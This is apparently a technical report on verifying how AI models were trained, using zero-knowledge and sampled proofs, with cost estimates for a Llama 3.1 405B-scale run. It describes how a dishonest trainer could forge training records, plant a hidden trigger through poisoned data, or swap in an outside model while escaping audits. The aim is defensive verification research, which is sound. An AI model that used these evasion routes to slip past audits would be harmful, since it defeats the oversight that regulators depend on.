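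Researchers call a false claim of this kind data forging. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes attacks that produce a complete record of batches and intermediate weights, from the random start to the final model. In principle, these attacks also threaten proofs of training, because if the substitute data lead to exactly the same weights, a proof based on them is valid even though the trainer used other data. Forging becomes much harder if the trainer must commit to the dataset before training and a public source of randomness sets the batch order.

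A trainer could also add a short, undeclared phase of training that teaches the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. If the auditor's sequences don't contain the phrase, the loss may hardly change. Tan and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in an image classifier by tampering with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The classifier was as accurate on clean test images as an ordinary one, although its score in the stability test was about 16 times worse. A proof of training would expose a separate secret phase, because the declared steps would end at different weights, but it wouldn't expose examples planted in the committed data.

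### When the outcome is enough

A customer who needs a model for biomedical text cares mainly about how well it handles that text. Liang and colleagues argue that the loss on unseen text is the standard measure of whether training achieved its goal. They cite a case where further training lowered the loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A proof with fresh test sequences would prevent a vendor from advertising such an improvement without achieving it. A regulator could also use such a proof to compare a model's errors on two groups of people. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

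Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) consider a model that trained on a person's data but carries a guarantee that it won't reveal private facts about them better for that person's privacy than one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts. They think a model's history is a poor guide to its behaviour, and note that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content that was not in their training data.

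They also argue that weights close to those of a good model don't ensure similar behaviour. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *abx* and *a* = 1,000, changing *b* by 0.01 shifts the output for *x* = 1 by 10. Such effects can multiply across many layers, which is another reason the optimum-vicinity method doesn't carry over to deep networks.

Alkhatib and colleagues want guarantees such as an upper limit on how often a model produces a harmful answer. Their main proposed method assumes that future inputs resemble the test data. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary customers, but someone looking for a prompt that extracts private data will deliberately choose unusual inputs. zkLLMPoT has the same limitation.

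Some rules concern the training itself, such as limits on computing power, licences for training data and differential privacy. For these rules, a test of the finished model can't replace evidence about the training. Some researchers try to prove only the relevant part of the training history. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) aim to tie a language model's answers to datasets that an authority has certified, without proving the whole training process.

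The audit system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues combines both kinds of proof. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the trainer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can then request a proof of any function of the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted material. Each later audit can reuse the first proof, but the trainer still has to prove every training step once.

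## An exact proof of every step of a frontier run

Testing a finished model can't show how much computation went into training it, so a law or treaty that limits training runs needs evidence about the training steps. The strongest evidence would be an exact proof of every operation in the run. Nobody has made one for a large language model, and any figure for its cost is extrapolated from measurements at a much smaller scale. Even for small models, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the full training but only estimated the cost of proving it.

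### From ten million weights to 405 billion

The table lists the main measurements of proved training steps.

| System | Weights | Batch | Hardware | Time per step | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 1,024 | 1,024 records | one CPU thread | 16 s (2 s without data checks) | logistic regression, whole run |
| Shamsabadi and colleagues | 41,000 | 1,024 images | CPU | about 25 min | private training of the last layer |
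| zkDL (Sun and colleagues) | 10.5 million | 64 images | one A100 | 0.84 s | forward and backward passes, with the optimizer left open |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 16 images | CPUs | 882 s | gradient descent, one proof for the whole run |
| VeriLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion, nearly all frozen | one example of unstated length | one A100 | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | one LoRA step |
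| VeriLoRA (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion, nearly all frozen | 2,048 tokens | one A100 | 327 s | one LoRA step |

None of these measurements includes Adam, and none covers a step that changes all the weights of a language model. The target here is Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 language model with 405 billion weights. It is no longer among the largest, but Meta published unusually full details of its training. For that training, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on 16,384 H100s (the successor to the A100) and a cost of $60 million to $120 million.

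At six operations per weight per token, that many operations correspond to 15.6 trillion tokens, which matches Meta's own figure. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for most of the run. The run took about 1.2 million steps and 30.8 million GPU-hours, or 78 days with all the processors working. If it cost $100 million, each GPU-hour cost $3.24.

### Scaling up a fixed-point proof

VeriLoRA comes closest to the target in model size. Liao and colleagues don't say how long their examples were, but Xia and colleagues timed the same program at several known lengths. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a step took 44.7 seconds with 64 tokens, 94.8 seconds with 512 and 327 seconds with 2,048.

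The time per token falls from 0.70 to 0.16 seconds as examples get longer. One reason is that opening the commitments to the frozen weights takes about 12.4 seconds at every length, so a longer example spreads this time over more tokens. Llama's training used sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of the run, so the longest measurement is the best starting point. Starting from the 64-token measurement would give a result more than four times as high.

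The simplest estimate makes three assumptions. The proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, the 327 seconds cover the whole model, and an hour on an A100 counts the same as an hour on an H100. Then

327 s / (13 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2,048) = 1.23 × 10<sup>−11</sup> s per weight and token,

1.23 × 10<sup>−11</sup> s × 405 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 7.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> s.

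This is about 22 billion GPU-hours, or 700 times as many as the training took. The third assumption makes the overhead look larger than it is, because training on A100s would have taken about three times as long, lowering the ratio to about 220.

The estimate leaves out most of what distinguishes full training from LoRA. The third matrix product would increase the proving time by up to half. New commitments at every step would add little, because the batches are so large. At zkLLM's speed, committing to 405 billion weights takes 8.5 GPU-hours, and committing to Adam's two averages as well brings the total to about 26. Over 1.2 million steps, this adds 31 million GPU-hours and raises the overhead from a factor of 700 to 701.

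Scaling by the number of weights is also only approximate. Llama 3.1 405B has 31 times as many weights as the 13-billion-parameter model, but it produces only about ten times as many ordinary intermediate values per token, because its layers are wider and wider layers do more multiplications for each value. It produces about 40 times as many attention scores per token, because the sequences are four times as long and the model has more layers and attention heads. Softmax took more than half of the proving time in the measurements of Liang and colleagues, so the overestimate for ordinary values and the underestimate for attention scores may roughly cancel out.

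### One layer or the whole model

The second assumption is probably wrong. Xia and colleagues state that their zkLLM times cover one layer but don't state how many layers their VeriLoRA times cover. Two of their other measurements suggest that the VeriLoRA times also cover one layer.

The reported proving time for the 7-billion-parameter model is 253 seconds at 2,048 tokens, 11,100 times as long as the same step without a proof. The step without a proof therefore took 0.023 seconds. A LoRA step through the whole model needs about 57 trillion operations, which would take an A100 at least 0.18 seconds at its full rated speed, but a single layer could easily run in 0.023 seconds.

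The other clue is the time for opening commitments. In zkLLM, opening the commitments for one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 12 seconds. VeriLoRA uses the same type of commitment on a model of the same size, and opening the weights takes 11.5 seconds. If those 11.5 seconds covered all 32 layers, VeriLoRA would be more than 30 times as fast as zkLLM at the same task.

If the 327 seconds cover only one of the larger model's 40 layers, a full step takes 3.6 hours to prove, and the overhead for Llama rises from 700 to 28,000. The times that Liao and colleagues published may also cover only one layer, although they say the times are for a complete step.

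The published speeds of inference provers provide a cross-check that doesn't depend on this question. The estimates below assume that proving a training step takes three times as long as proving a forward pass. A picosecond is 10<sup>−12</sup> seconds.

| Starting point | Hardware | Training proof, per weight and token | Overhead for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA, if timed on one layer | A100 | 490 picoseconds | 28,000 |
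| zkLLM's forward pass, times three | A100 | 90 picoseconds | 5,100 |
| VeriLoRA, if timed on the whole model | A100 | 12 picoseconds | 700 |
| Sable's forward pass, times three | RTX PRO 6000 | 2.1 picoseconds | 120 |
| Attestable's forward pass, times three | H100 | 1.8 picoseconds | 100 |

The zkLLM figure is another reason to doubt the estimate of 700. VeriLoRA uses largely the same techniques, so it is unlikely to prove both passes in less than half the time zkLLM needs for one. An overhead of between 5,000 and 30,000 seems most realistic for the provers that researchers have applied to language model training.

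The last two rows describe provers that don't exist yet, because Sable and Attestable's program prove only inference. Sable also gets much of its speed from 8-bit integers, which are too coarse for training. It doesn't hide the weights either. Attestable reported its speed itself, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results. By 12 August the company had not disclosed its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the tests.

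Research code can also be faster than a finished system because it leaves out a check. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified, the proof doesn't tie the calculation to the values of the weights, so a proof with altered weights still passes.

Memory is also a practical difficulty. Memory use for the 13-billion-parameter step at 2,048 tokens peaked at 56 gigabytes. One layer of Llama 3.1 405B has about 3.2 billion weights, which take up more than 100 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, so the prover would have to split every layer into pieces.

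### Proving every multiplication in floating point

All these estimates are for a model trained with integers. Meta, like nearly every developer of large models, trains in floating point, so a fixed-point proof would apply to Llama only if the run had used fixed-point arithmetic from the start. A prover could instead try to prove the floating-point operations.

Sumcheck doesn't work directly for this because floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. If a processor adds 1 to 16,777,216, the exact result doesn't fit, and the processor rounds it back to 16,777,216. Adding another 1 has no effect either. But if the processor adds the two ones first and then adds the result to 16,777,216, it gets 16,777,218. The result of a long calculation is therefore not a true sum of its terms, and an exact proof has to check the rounding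 after every addition.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving each multiply-add takes about 90 constraints. The proof splits the inputs into sign, exponent and significant digits, multiplies the digits as integers, and checks that the running total follows the official rounding rule. A general-purpose prover, with no circuit built for the operation, would need about 1,000 processor instructions to imitate each multiply-add.

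The Llama run contains 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> multiply-adds, since each one counts as two operations. At 90 constraints each, that makes 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> constraints. If a GPU proves a million constraints per second, which is an assumption about general-purpose provers and not a measurement, the proof takes

1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> / 10<sup>6</sup> = 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> GPU-seconds,

or 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> GPU-hours. The overhead is about 1.5 × 10<sup>10</sup>, or 15 billion.

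The assumed speed may be much too low. Sable commits to roughly a billion small field elements per second. If a prover handled constraints at that rate, the overhead would fall by a factor of 1,000, to 15 million, which is still hundreds of times the highest fixed-point estimate.

The gap exists because sumcheck lets the prover work through a layer's input and output values, whereas the floating-point proof has to go through every multiply-add individually. In a layer with 16,384 inputs and as many outputs, each token involves about 33,000 values but 268 million multiply-adds.

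Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that an auditor pick a random sample of a frontier run's operations to check, because they consider exact checking of matrix products too computationally demanding. They also write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with a million or more parameters. This holds only for native floating point, since zkDL and Kaizen have demonstrated such proofs for models with about ten million parameters in fixed-point arithmetic.

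### Where the estimate of 500,000 comes from

Published assessments of whether such proofs are feasible have been pessimistic. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, who proposed a system for monitoring large training runs, wrote that they couldn't efficiently handle "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models" (quoted by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues). Researchers have since published proofs of single fine-tuning steps on models with billions of parameters, but his judgement still holds for long sequences of steps.

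*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, estimates in a footnote an overhead of about 500,000 for inference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite this number, but as an overhead for training.

The footnote starts from zkLLM's 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and takes this as the time to prove one token. It then cites a benchmark in which the same type of graphics processor generates 668 tokens per second without a proof. Multiplying the two gives

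803 × 668 ≈ 536,000,

which Baker and colleagues round to 500,000.

The 803 seconds, however, cover a pass over 2,048 tokens. According to the footnote, zkLLM already uses most of the processor's capacity, so it couldn't prove several passes at once. That is a good reason to expect only one pass per 803 seconds, but not to expect only one token. Dividing by 2,048 gives 0.39 seconds per token and an overhead factor of about 260.

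The corrected number is probably somewhat low, because zkLLM proves a pass over a finished text, which uses a graphics processor more efficiently than generating text token by token. zkLLM's overhead was more than 2,000 when measured against a processor running at half its peak speed. By either measure, the figure of 500,000 is more than 200 times too high for inference, and it was not an estimate for training.

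Their conclusion that the overhead was enormous in early 2025 still holds after the correction. They also object that these proofs don't hide a model's architecture (the plan of its layers and their sizes), which developers often treat as a trade secret, and a faster prover would not solve that problem.

### What could bring the overhead down

Rebuilding a training prover around small fields and hash-based commitments, as Sable has done for inference, would bring the largest gain within reach. The estimates based on zkLLM and Sable differ by a factor of about 43, though some of that difference comes from a newer chip and the missing zero-knowledge layer. A smaller field alone doesn't bring the whole gain. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with an elliptic-curve commitment over a 254-bit field and with a hash-based commitment over a 31-bit field. The second proof took about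 a third less time but was about seven times as large.

Training would lose part of this gain because it needs more precision than Sable's 8-bit integers. Splitting 16-bit numbers into 8-bit pieces turns each product into four smaller ones, and splitting 32-bit numbers turns it into sixteen. This would mainly slow the matrix products, which take only part of the proving time, and some tables may not need the full precision. For training, a gain of ten to twenty times over zkLLM seems more likely than the full 43. That would put the overhead at roughly 250 to 500.

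All the provers in these estimates already run on graphics processors (GPUs), so switching to GPUs brings no further gain. But provers could use them better, because most leave the tensor cores idle. These are low-precision matrix units. The TensorZKP system does field arithmetic on them and is reportedly 36 times as fast as a prover that uses a GPU's ordinary units.

Such speedups shrink when only part of a proof gets faster. Another system, Chimera, made sumcheck 8 times as fast on a graphics processor, but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. In VeriLoRA's step at 2,048 tokens, openings take about a quarter of the time, so even instant openings would make the whole proof only about 1.35 times as fast. Xia and colleagues also tried four software improvements on one layer of zkLLM. Some saved a second or two and others added as much, and the total went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

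Special chips could in principle speed up proving by another factor of ten or more. In the review by Xia and colleagues, two designs are reported to be 12 and 46 times as fast as a graphics processor. But the review found no chip designed specifically for lookup arguments, which take 27% to 39% of VeriLoRA's proving time. If lookups took 30% of the original time and a chip made everything else 46 times as fast, the whole proof would be only about three times as fast. Only three of the twenty accelerators in the review have reported tests on neural networks, all of them convolutional. Proof systems also change so quickly that a chip could be obsolete before it is finished.

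If a model were trained in low-precision integers, the prover wouldn't have to recompute it in field arithmetic. At 2,048 tokens, this recomputation takes 16% to 19% of the proving time in VeriLoRA and 44% in zkLLM, so removing it entirely would make the proofs 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. More importantly, a fixed-point proof would then cover the actual training run. It is not known whether a frontier model can be trained this way without losing quality, and the results for inference don't settle the question.

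For developers who stay with floating point, the most promising idea is a sumcheck that tolerates rounding errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, as a starting point. Such a sumcheck would show that a floating-point result is close to the true sum without checking each rounding. In the layer with 16,384 inputs and outputs, it could reduce the number of items per token from 268 million to about 33,000, a factor of 8,000. If each item still took as much computation to prove, the overhead would fall from 15 billion to about 2 million, or from 15 million to about 1,900 with the faster prover.

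That is a best case, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list applying the method to floating-point matrix products as an open problem. The tolerance also weakens the guarantee, because a dishonest trainer could choose errors that stay within the limit but all push the weights in the same direction. Over 1.2 million steps, these errors might add up to a different model. A protocol would need to limit the total drift as well as each error.

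These gains don't fully multiply, because tensor cores and special chips speed up much of the same arithmetic, and tensor cores are useful partly because the fields are small. The overhead today is 5,000 to 30,000. A few hundred looks achievable with known techniques, and 100 with some further progress. Getting to ten would require hardware that speeds up every part of the proof, including lookups.

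### Processors and money

The table below converts the overheads into resources for a $100 million run. It assumes that provers rent the same processors at the same price and must finish in the same 78 days as the training. The figures exclude the cost of the training itself.

| Overhead | GPU-hours | Processors needed for 78 days | Cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 billion | 1.6 million | $10 billion |
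| 700 | 22 billion | 11 million | $70 billion |
| 5,000 | 154 billion | 82 million | $500 billion |
| 28,000 | 860 billion | 460 million | $2.8 trillion |
| 100,000 | 3.1 trillion | 1.6 billion | $10 trillion |
| 15 billion | 4.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 250 trillion | $1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At an overhead of 100, the processors would need about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. On Meta's 16,384 processors alone, the proof would take 21 years. At an overhead of 100,000, the processors would need about a third of the world's electricity, and the proof would take more than 21,000 years on Meta's cluster.

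The work is parallel enough to occupy 1.6 million processors, because each batch contains about 2,000 sequences and different machines can prove different sequences, layers and steps. If the provers fell behind, the trainer would have to store the weights and Adam's averages for them. At four bytes per number, that is 4.9 terabytes per step, or 5.8 exabytes (million terabytes) for the whole run. Saving only every hundredth step and rerunning the steps in between would reduce this to 58 petabytes.

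Verifying the proofs would also take a lot of computation. For the 13-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens, Xia and colleagues measured 46.9 seconds to verify VeriLoRA's proof, 14% of the proving time. If proving takes 700 times as many GPU-hours as training, verifying every proof separately would take about 100 times as many as training. The verifier could repeat the run with far less computation if the trainer revealed the weights and data. An exact proof of a frontier run therefore makes sense only if the prover merges the separate proofs into a short one, as Kaizen does.

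A large company or a government could afford ten billion dollars, so an exact proof of a run like Llama's is conceivable. A state might pay that much once, to settle a dispute about a particular model. No developer seems likely to pay it routinely, since the same money would buy a hundred more training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification should add only a single-digit percentage to the cost of training. An exact proof that costs 100 times as much as training would have to become 2,000 times cheaper to meet a limit of 5%.

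## Sampled proofs: checking a few steps of a 405-billion-parameter run

In a sampled proof, the trainer commits to a record of the whole run, the auditor picks a few places in it at random, and the trainer proves only those. This can catch a trainer who cheats on many steps. If 30% of the steps in a run are false, 14 steps picked at random include at least one false step 99.3% of the time. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed such a design for runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B and estimated that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Nobody has built the prover, and the proposal's numbers are estimates, apart from some measurements of training speed.

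### Random steps in 2019

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *VeriML*, proved randomly chosen training steps for customers who rent a server to train a model. A dishonest server might bill for 100,000 steps and run only 70,000. If a share *f* of the steps is false, *k* random checks miss all of them with probability

(1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *f* = 0.3, ten checks miss with a probability of 2.8% and 14 checks with 0.7%. The length of the run hardly matters.

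If the customer announced in advance which steps it would check, the server would run only those, so the server sends a short identifier for every step before the customer chooses. The largest neural network in the tests had two hidden layers of 128 units. Proving one step on 128 images took 16.7 seconds on a desktop computer, so 14 proofs would take about four minutes and 100,000 would take 19 days.

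The identifier is a hash of a weighted sum of the model's weights, which keeps the proof small, but the server knows the coefficients beforehand. With coefficients 2 and 3, the weights (4, 1) and (1, 3) both give 11, so a server could commit to one pair and later show the other. In their security argument, Zhao and colleagues treat such a match as a matter of luck, but a server that knows the coefficients can construct one. A Merkle tree over all the weights doesn't have this problem.

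### Commitments, network traffic and challenges

The 2026 design uses Merkle trees and adds a witness that the trainer doesn't control. It works in five stages:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a specification of one training step. Only a hash of the specification is public, so the model's architecture stays secret. This answers one of the objections that Baker and colleagues raised.
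2. During training, the processors hash six tables per layer at every step: the layer's input and output, the attention output, and the queries, keys and values. The fingerprints form a chain, so the trainer can't change or reorder them later.
3. A device on the cables between the servers hashes the traffic independently.
4. When the record is complete, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and table entries the trainer must prove.
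5. The trainer reloads the weights, runs the challenged step again on its own processors, and proves that the sampled entries are correct and match the earlier records.

Without the device in stage 3, every record would come from the trainer, who could train a large model while making commitments for a small decoy run. In the strongest version, the auditor owns the device. A weaker version uses a programmable network card that signs its own reports, which requires trusting the card's maker. Neither version monitors the traffic between processors inside one server.

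The protocol seems to reveal the sampled entries too early. To save time during training, the trainer doesn't hash two large tables in each feed-forward block until someone challenges the step. In the formal version of the protocol, however, a single seed determines both the steps and the entries to check. The trainer would then know the sampled entries before committing to those two tables, and could put false values only in entries that won't be checked. Choosing the entries with a second seed, revealed after the trainer commits to the tables, would fix this.

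### Checking single entries in floating point

The proof covers the processors' actual floating-point arithmetic. To check one output entry of a layer with 16,384 inputs, the prover opens the commitments to one row of inputs and one column of weights, then proves all 16,384 multiply-adds in the declared order. At the earlier figure of about 90 constraints per multiply-add, one entry takes about 1.5 million. The auditor picks 4,605 entries from each table.

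Integer arithmetic allows a much stronger check, which VeriML uses. Suppose the table *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the trainer claims that their product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random column *r*, say (1, 2), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Both are (63, 143). If the trainer had claimed 51 instead of 50, *Cr* would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. A verifier who uses this method, Freivalds' algorithm, with random numbers from a large field will almost certainly detect even a single false entry.

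In floating point, the two sides of the check would round differently, so it would reject correct results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore sample individual entries, which can miss a small change.

### Seven hours for one step

The query projection, one of seven weight tables in a layer, illustrates the cost estimate. An entry of the output and an entry of the input gradient each take 16,384 multiply-adds. An entry of the weight gradient takes one per token, and the estimate assumes 2,048 tokens. Together that makes

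(16,384 + 16,384 + 2,048) × 90 × 4,605 = 1.44 × 10<sup>10</sup> constraints.

Including the other tables, the attention mechanism and the activations, a layer takes 2.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> constraints, and 126 layers take 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>. If each GPU handles a million constraints per second, as assumed earlier, 1,024 GPUs need about seven hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $14,000.

These sums are correct, given the assumptions. The optimizer adds little to the proof, because 4,605 Adam updates per table add only a few billion constraints. Nearly all the savings come from checking so few steps. Even this sampled proof uses about 7,200 GPU-hours, while an average step of Meta's run took about 26 GPU-hours.

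The paper's comparison with an unsampled proof contains an error. It puts the cost of checking every entry at 5.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> constraints per step. Each layer has about 3.19 billion weights, so 2,048 tokens and three products per table give

3.19 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2,048 × 3 × 90 × 126 = 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

The published figure is 25 times too high for that number of tokens. Sampling therefore reduces the work by a factor of about 8,500, compared with the 82,000 that the paper reports. The error doesn't affect the estimate of $14,000, but other assumptions do:

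- Checking an attention output takes four times as much work at Llama's usual sequence length of 8,192 tokens, which raises the cost of the whole step by about 70%. The estimate also uses only 500 samples for attention. They miss a change to 1% of the entries with a probability of 0.7%.
- The proof must tie every number in a sampled row or column to a commitment, but the estimate includes only six short checks per entry. If the Merkle tree has one number per leaf, as its stated depth suggests, rebuilding the hash of one row takes about 1.2 million constraints, almost as many as the arithmetic. A column takes far more unless the trainer also builds a second tree in column order.
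- Ninety constraints per multiply-add may be too few. The paper gives a range of 50 to 150. Melissaris and colleagues, citing earlier work on exact floating-point proofs, put a single addition or multiplication at hundreds to thousands.

The assumed proving speed could also be too low. At Sable's rate of about a billion field elements per second, the same check would cost about $14, though nobody has shown such a speed for floating-point constraints.

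Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mix of many small challenges and a few large ones for a run of 100,000 steps:

| Challenge | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| Forward or backward pass of one layer | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| Full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| **All** | | | **$326,000** |

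This is about 0.33% of a training budget of $100 million. The plan also includes a proof of the first step, on a batch that the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the data and weights. The paper prices this at about $1,000 by scaling the cost down for a smaller batch. But the cost of a sampled entry depends mostly on the width of the layers, so a small batch saves little, and $14,000 is more realistic.

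### One gradient entry, 16 million tokens

The assumption of 2,048 tokens matters most for the weight gradients. An entry of d*W* is a sum over every token in the batch, and Meta's batches mostly held 16 million. One entry then takes 1.4 billion constraints. A full-step check samples 4,605 entries from each of 882 weight tables, so the weight gradients alone take

4,605 × 882 × 16,000,000 × 90 = 5.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> constraints.

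That is about 225 times the published total for a full step. The check would take 66 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost $3.2 million. Ten checks would use about a third of the training budget.

Most of this cost would disappear if the processors that share a batch made separate commitments. Suppose 128 groups of processors each handle 125,000 tokens and commit to their own gradients. The auditor could sample 4,605 entries per table from all the groups' gradients together, then take another 4,605 entries and check that the groups' values add up to the total. Checking a full step would then cost about $40,000, nearly three times the published estimate.

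The saving weakens the guarantee. The auditor will almost certainly notice if one group's gradient for a table is entirely false. But a trainer could falsify 1% of the entries in a single group's gradient, which would change 1% of the entries in the total gradient by any amount the trainer chose. Only one in 12,800 of the entries from which the auditor samples would be false, so the chance of detection falls from near certainty to 30%.

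The design would have to specify these commitments. Its list of six tables hashed during training contains no gradients, although the paper's overview figure and worked example include them. The groups could commit to their gradients when the auditor challenges a step, as long as the auditor picks the entries after they commit. This wouldn't slow down training itself.

### The odds of catching a change

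Within a checked step, the odds depend on how much of a table the trainer changed:

| Share of entries changed | Chance of detection with 4,605 samples | Samples needed to miss with probability 10<sup>−20</sup> | Approximate cost of a full-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | all but certain | 4,605 | $14,000 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 46,000 | $140,000 |
| 0.01% | 37% | 460,000 | $1.4 million |

The last column uses the published estimate for 2,048 tokens. On the problem of small changes, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that the auditor can take more samples and that the 1% setting can be changed. They do not determine how small a change could still benefit a cheating trainer. Swapping one training sequence of 8,192 tokens affects about 0.05% of a batch of 16 million tokens. An auditor that sampled 4,605 entries of the first layer's input would detect the swap about 90% of the time.

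The auditor also has to pick the right steps. If a trainer alters 100 of 100,000 steps, ten full-step checks have only a 1% chance of including an altered one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 checks, which cost $42 million at the published price. The 10,000 small challenges help if most of an altered step is false. But a step contains about 2,600 matrix products, and if only one is false in each altered step, all 10,000 challenges together have a 0.4% chance of finding a false product.

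Second, the commitments must match from layer to layer and from step to step, as in several earlier systems. This stops a trainer from secretly replacing a table between two operations, so every false value must come from a false operation.

However, a trainer can cheat with a single false operation. They could replace the whole model in one weight update with a model trained elsewhere, then continue honestly. Checking that step would expose the swap, but ten checks in 100,000 steps have only a one in 10,000 chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe the guarantee as "detection-grade". In their formal analysis, an auditor who checks 1,000 steps when the trainer has corrupted 1% of all steps has about a 0.004% chance of picking none of the corrupted ones. At $14,000 each, those checks would cost $14 million.

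A low chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is severe. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the standard rule that a party wanting to stay undetected won't cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating. With a 1% chance of detection, that loss must be more than 100 times the trainer's gain.

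More checks also bring more false alarms. By the paper's figures, processors silently produce a wrong result about once in 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which would mean 300 to 3,000 errors in Llama's run. An honest trainer may be unable to reproduce a step that contains such an error, and the protocol treats a failed re-run as a violation. If every error spoils one of the 1.2 million steps, 1,000 full-step checks have a 23% to 92% chance of hitting at least one spoiled step. According to the paper, distinguishing such errors from deliberate changes is an open problem.

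### Cheaper checks for a compute threshold

The proposal is most convincing for the narrower question of whether a run used more computation than the trainer declared. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk, and it relies on developers to report their own totals. The specification fixes the number of operations per step, so multiplying that by the number of steps gives the total. With batches of 16 million tokens, Llama's run needed about 3.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per step and would have crossed the EU threshold after about 257,000 steps.

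A trainer who wants to stay below a threshold must hide a large amount of work, which leaves traces in many places. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to do so:

- A model with wider layers has weight tables of a different shape, so an opening of the committed weights fails.
- A model with more layers produces more network traffic than declared, and its gradients don't match the declared depth.
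- Extra training data shows up when the auditor opens random inputs that don't belong to the committed dataset. If the trainer used α times the declared data, *Q* openings miss this with probability α<sup>−*Q*</sup>. Two openings detect tenfold data with 99% probability, seven detect double the data, and 49 detect an extra 10%.
- Extra steps appear in the network record, which the auditor compares with the declared number of steps.

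The estimated cost of these checks is $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 random full-step checks.

All four checks cover only the declared run on the monitored machines. A trainer could do most of the work elsewhere and present the result as the initial weights, or swap it in at a later step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list proof of where the initial weights came from as a future upgrade. A public random seed for the initial weights would probably provide that proof, but a later swap would still be hard to catch.

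Other approaches look for undeclared training directly. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checks that a datacentre isn't doing frontier training. The checks rely on compartmentalization, a property that ordinary inference work has and frontier training can't have. A count of the declared operations would be more informative if it were combined with such checks on other datacentres.

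Cankaya expects total operations to be too coarse a measure in any case. An agreement between rival states might restrict a model's training data or its uses, and counting operations would do little to verify either. Rules on training data would need denser sampling than a compute threshold, because a small amount of forbidden data leaves little evidence.

### Re-running steps in a guarded room

The main alternative also uses random samples but needs no cryptographic proof of the arithmetic. In Cankaya's preferred plan, the trainer's data enters an isolated room inside its own datacentre. At least three small clusters in the room repeat the sampled computation, including one trusted by the trainer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Only a minimal result leaves the room, and only if the clusters agree. Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback if they mature.

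Re-running a step is far cheaper than proving it. If the clusters are as efficient as Meta's, three re-runs of an average Llama step cost about $160, so the $326,000 in the table of challenges would pay for checking about 2,100 steps. If 0.1% of the steps were altered, the chance of checking at least one altered step would be 88%, compared with 1% for ten full-step proofs. Each re-run would also cover all the entries of a step. The $160 leaves out the cost of building and guarding the room, and both sides must trust that nothing leaks from it. A proof avoids that risk because the trainer's data never reaches a machine the auditor controls.

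Cankaya considers sampling useful once an auditor can run hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period. The proposed mix includes that many checks of single operations and layers, but not of full training steps.

### Thirteen open problems

Most of the estimated 2% to 10% overhead comes from changes to training. Processors must give exactly the same result every time, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with 8,192. The higher figure is more relevant to Llama. Dividing single matrix products among the processors of one server could add another 6% to 10%, though some of this delay may overlap with ordinary computation. Hashing adds an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%. Storing the weights of the last 100 steps, about nine minutes of training at Meta's pace, takes 81 terabytes. Challenges about older steps require a full archive or saved checkpoints.

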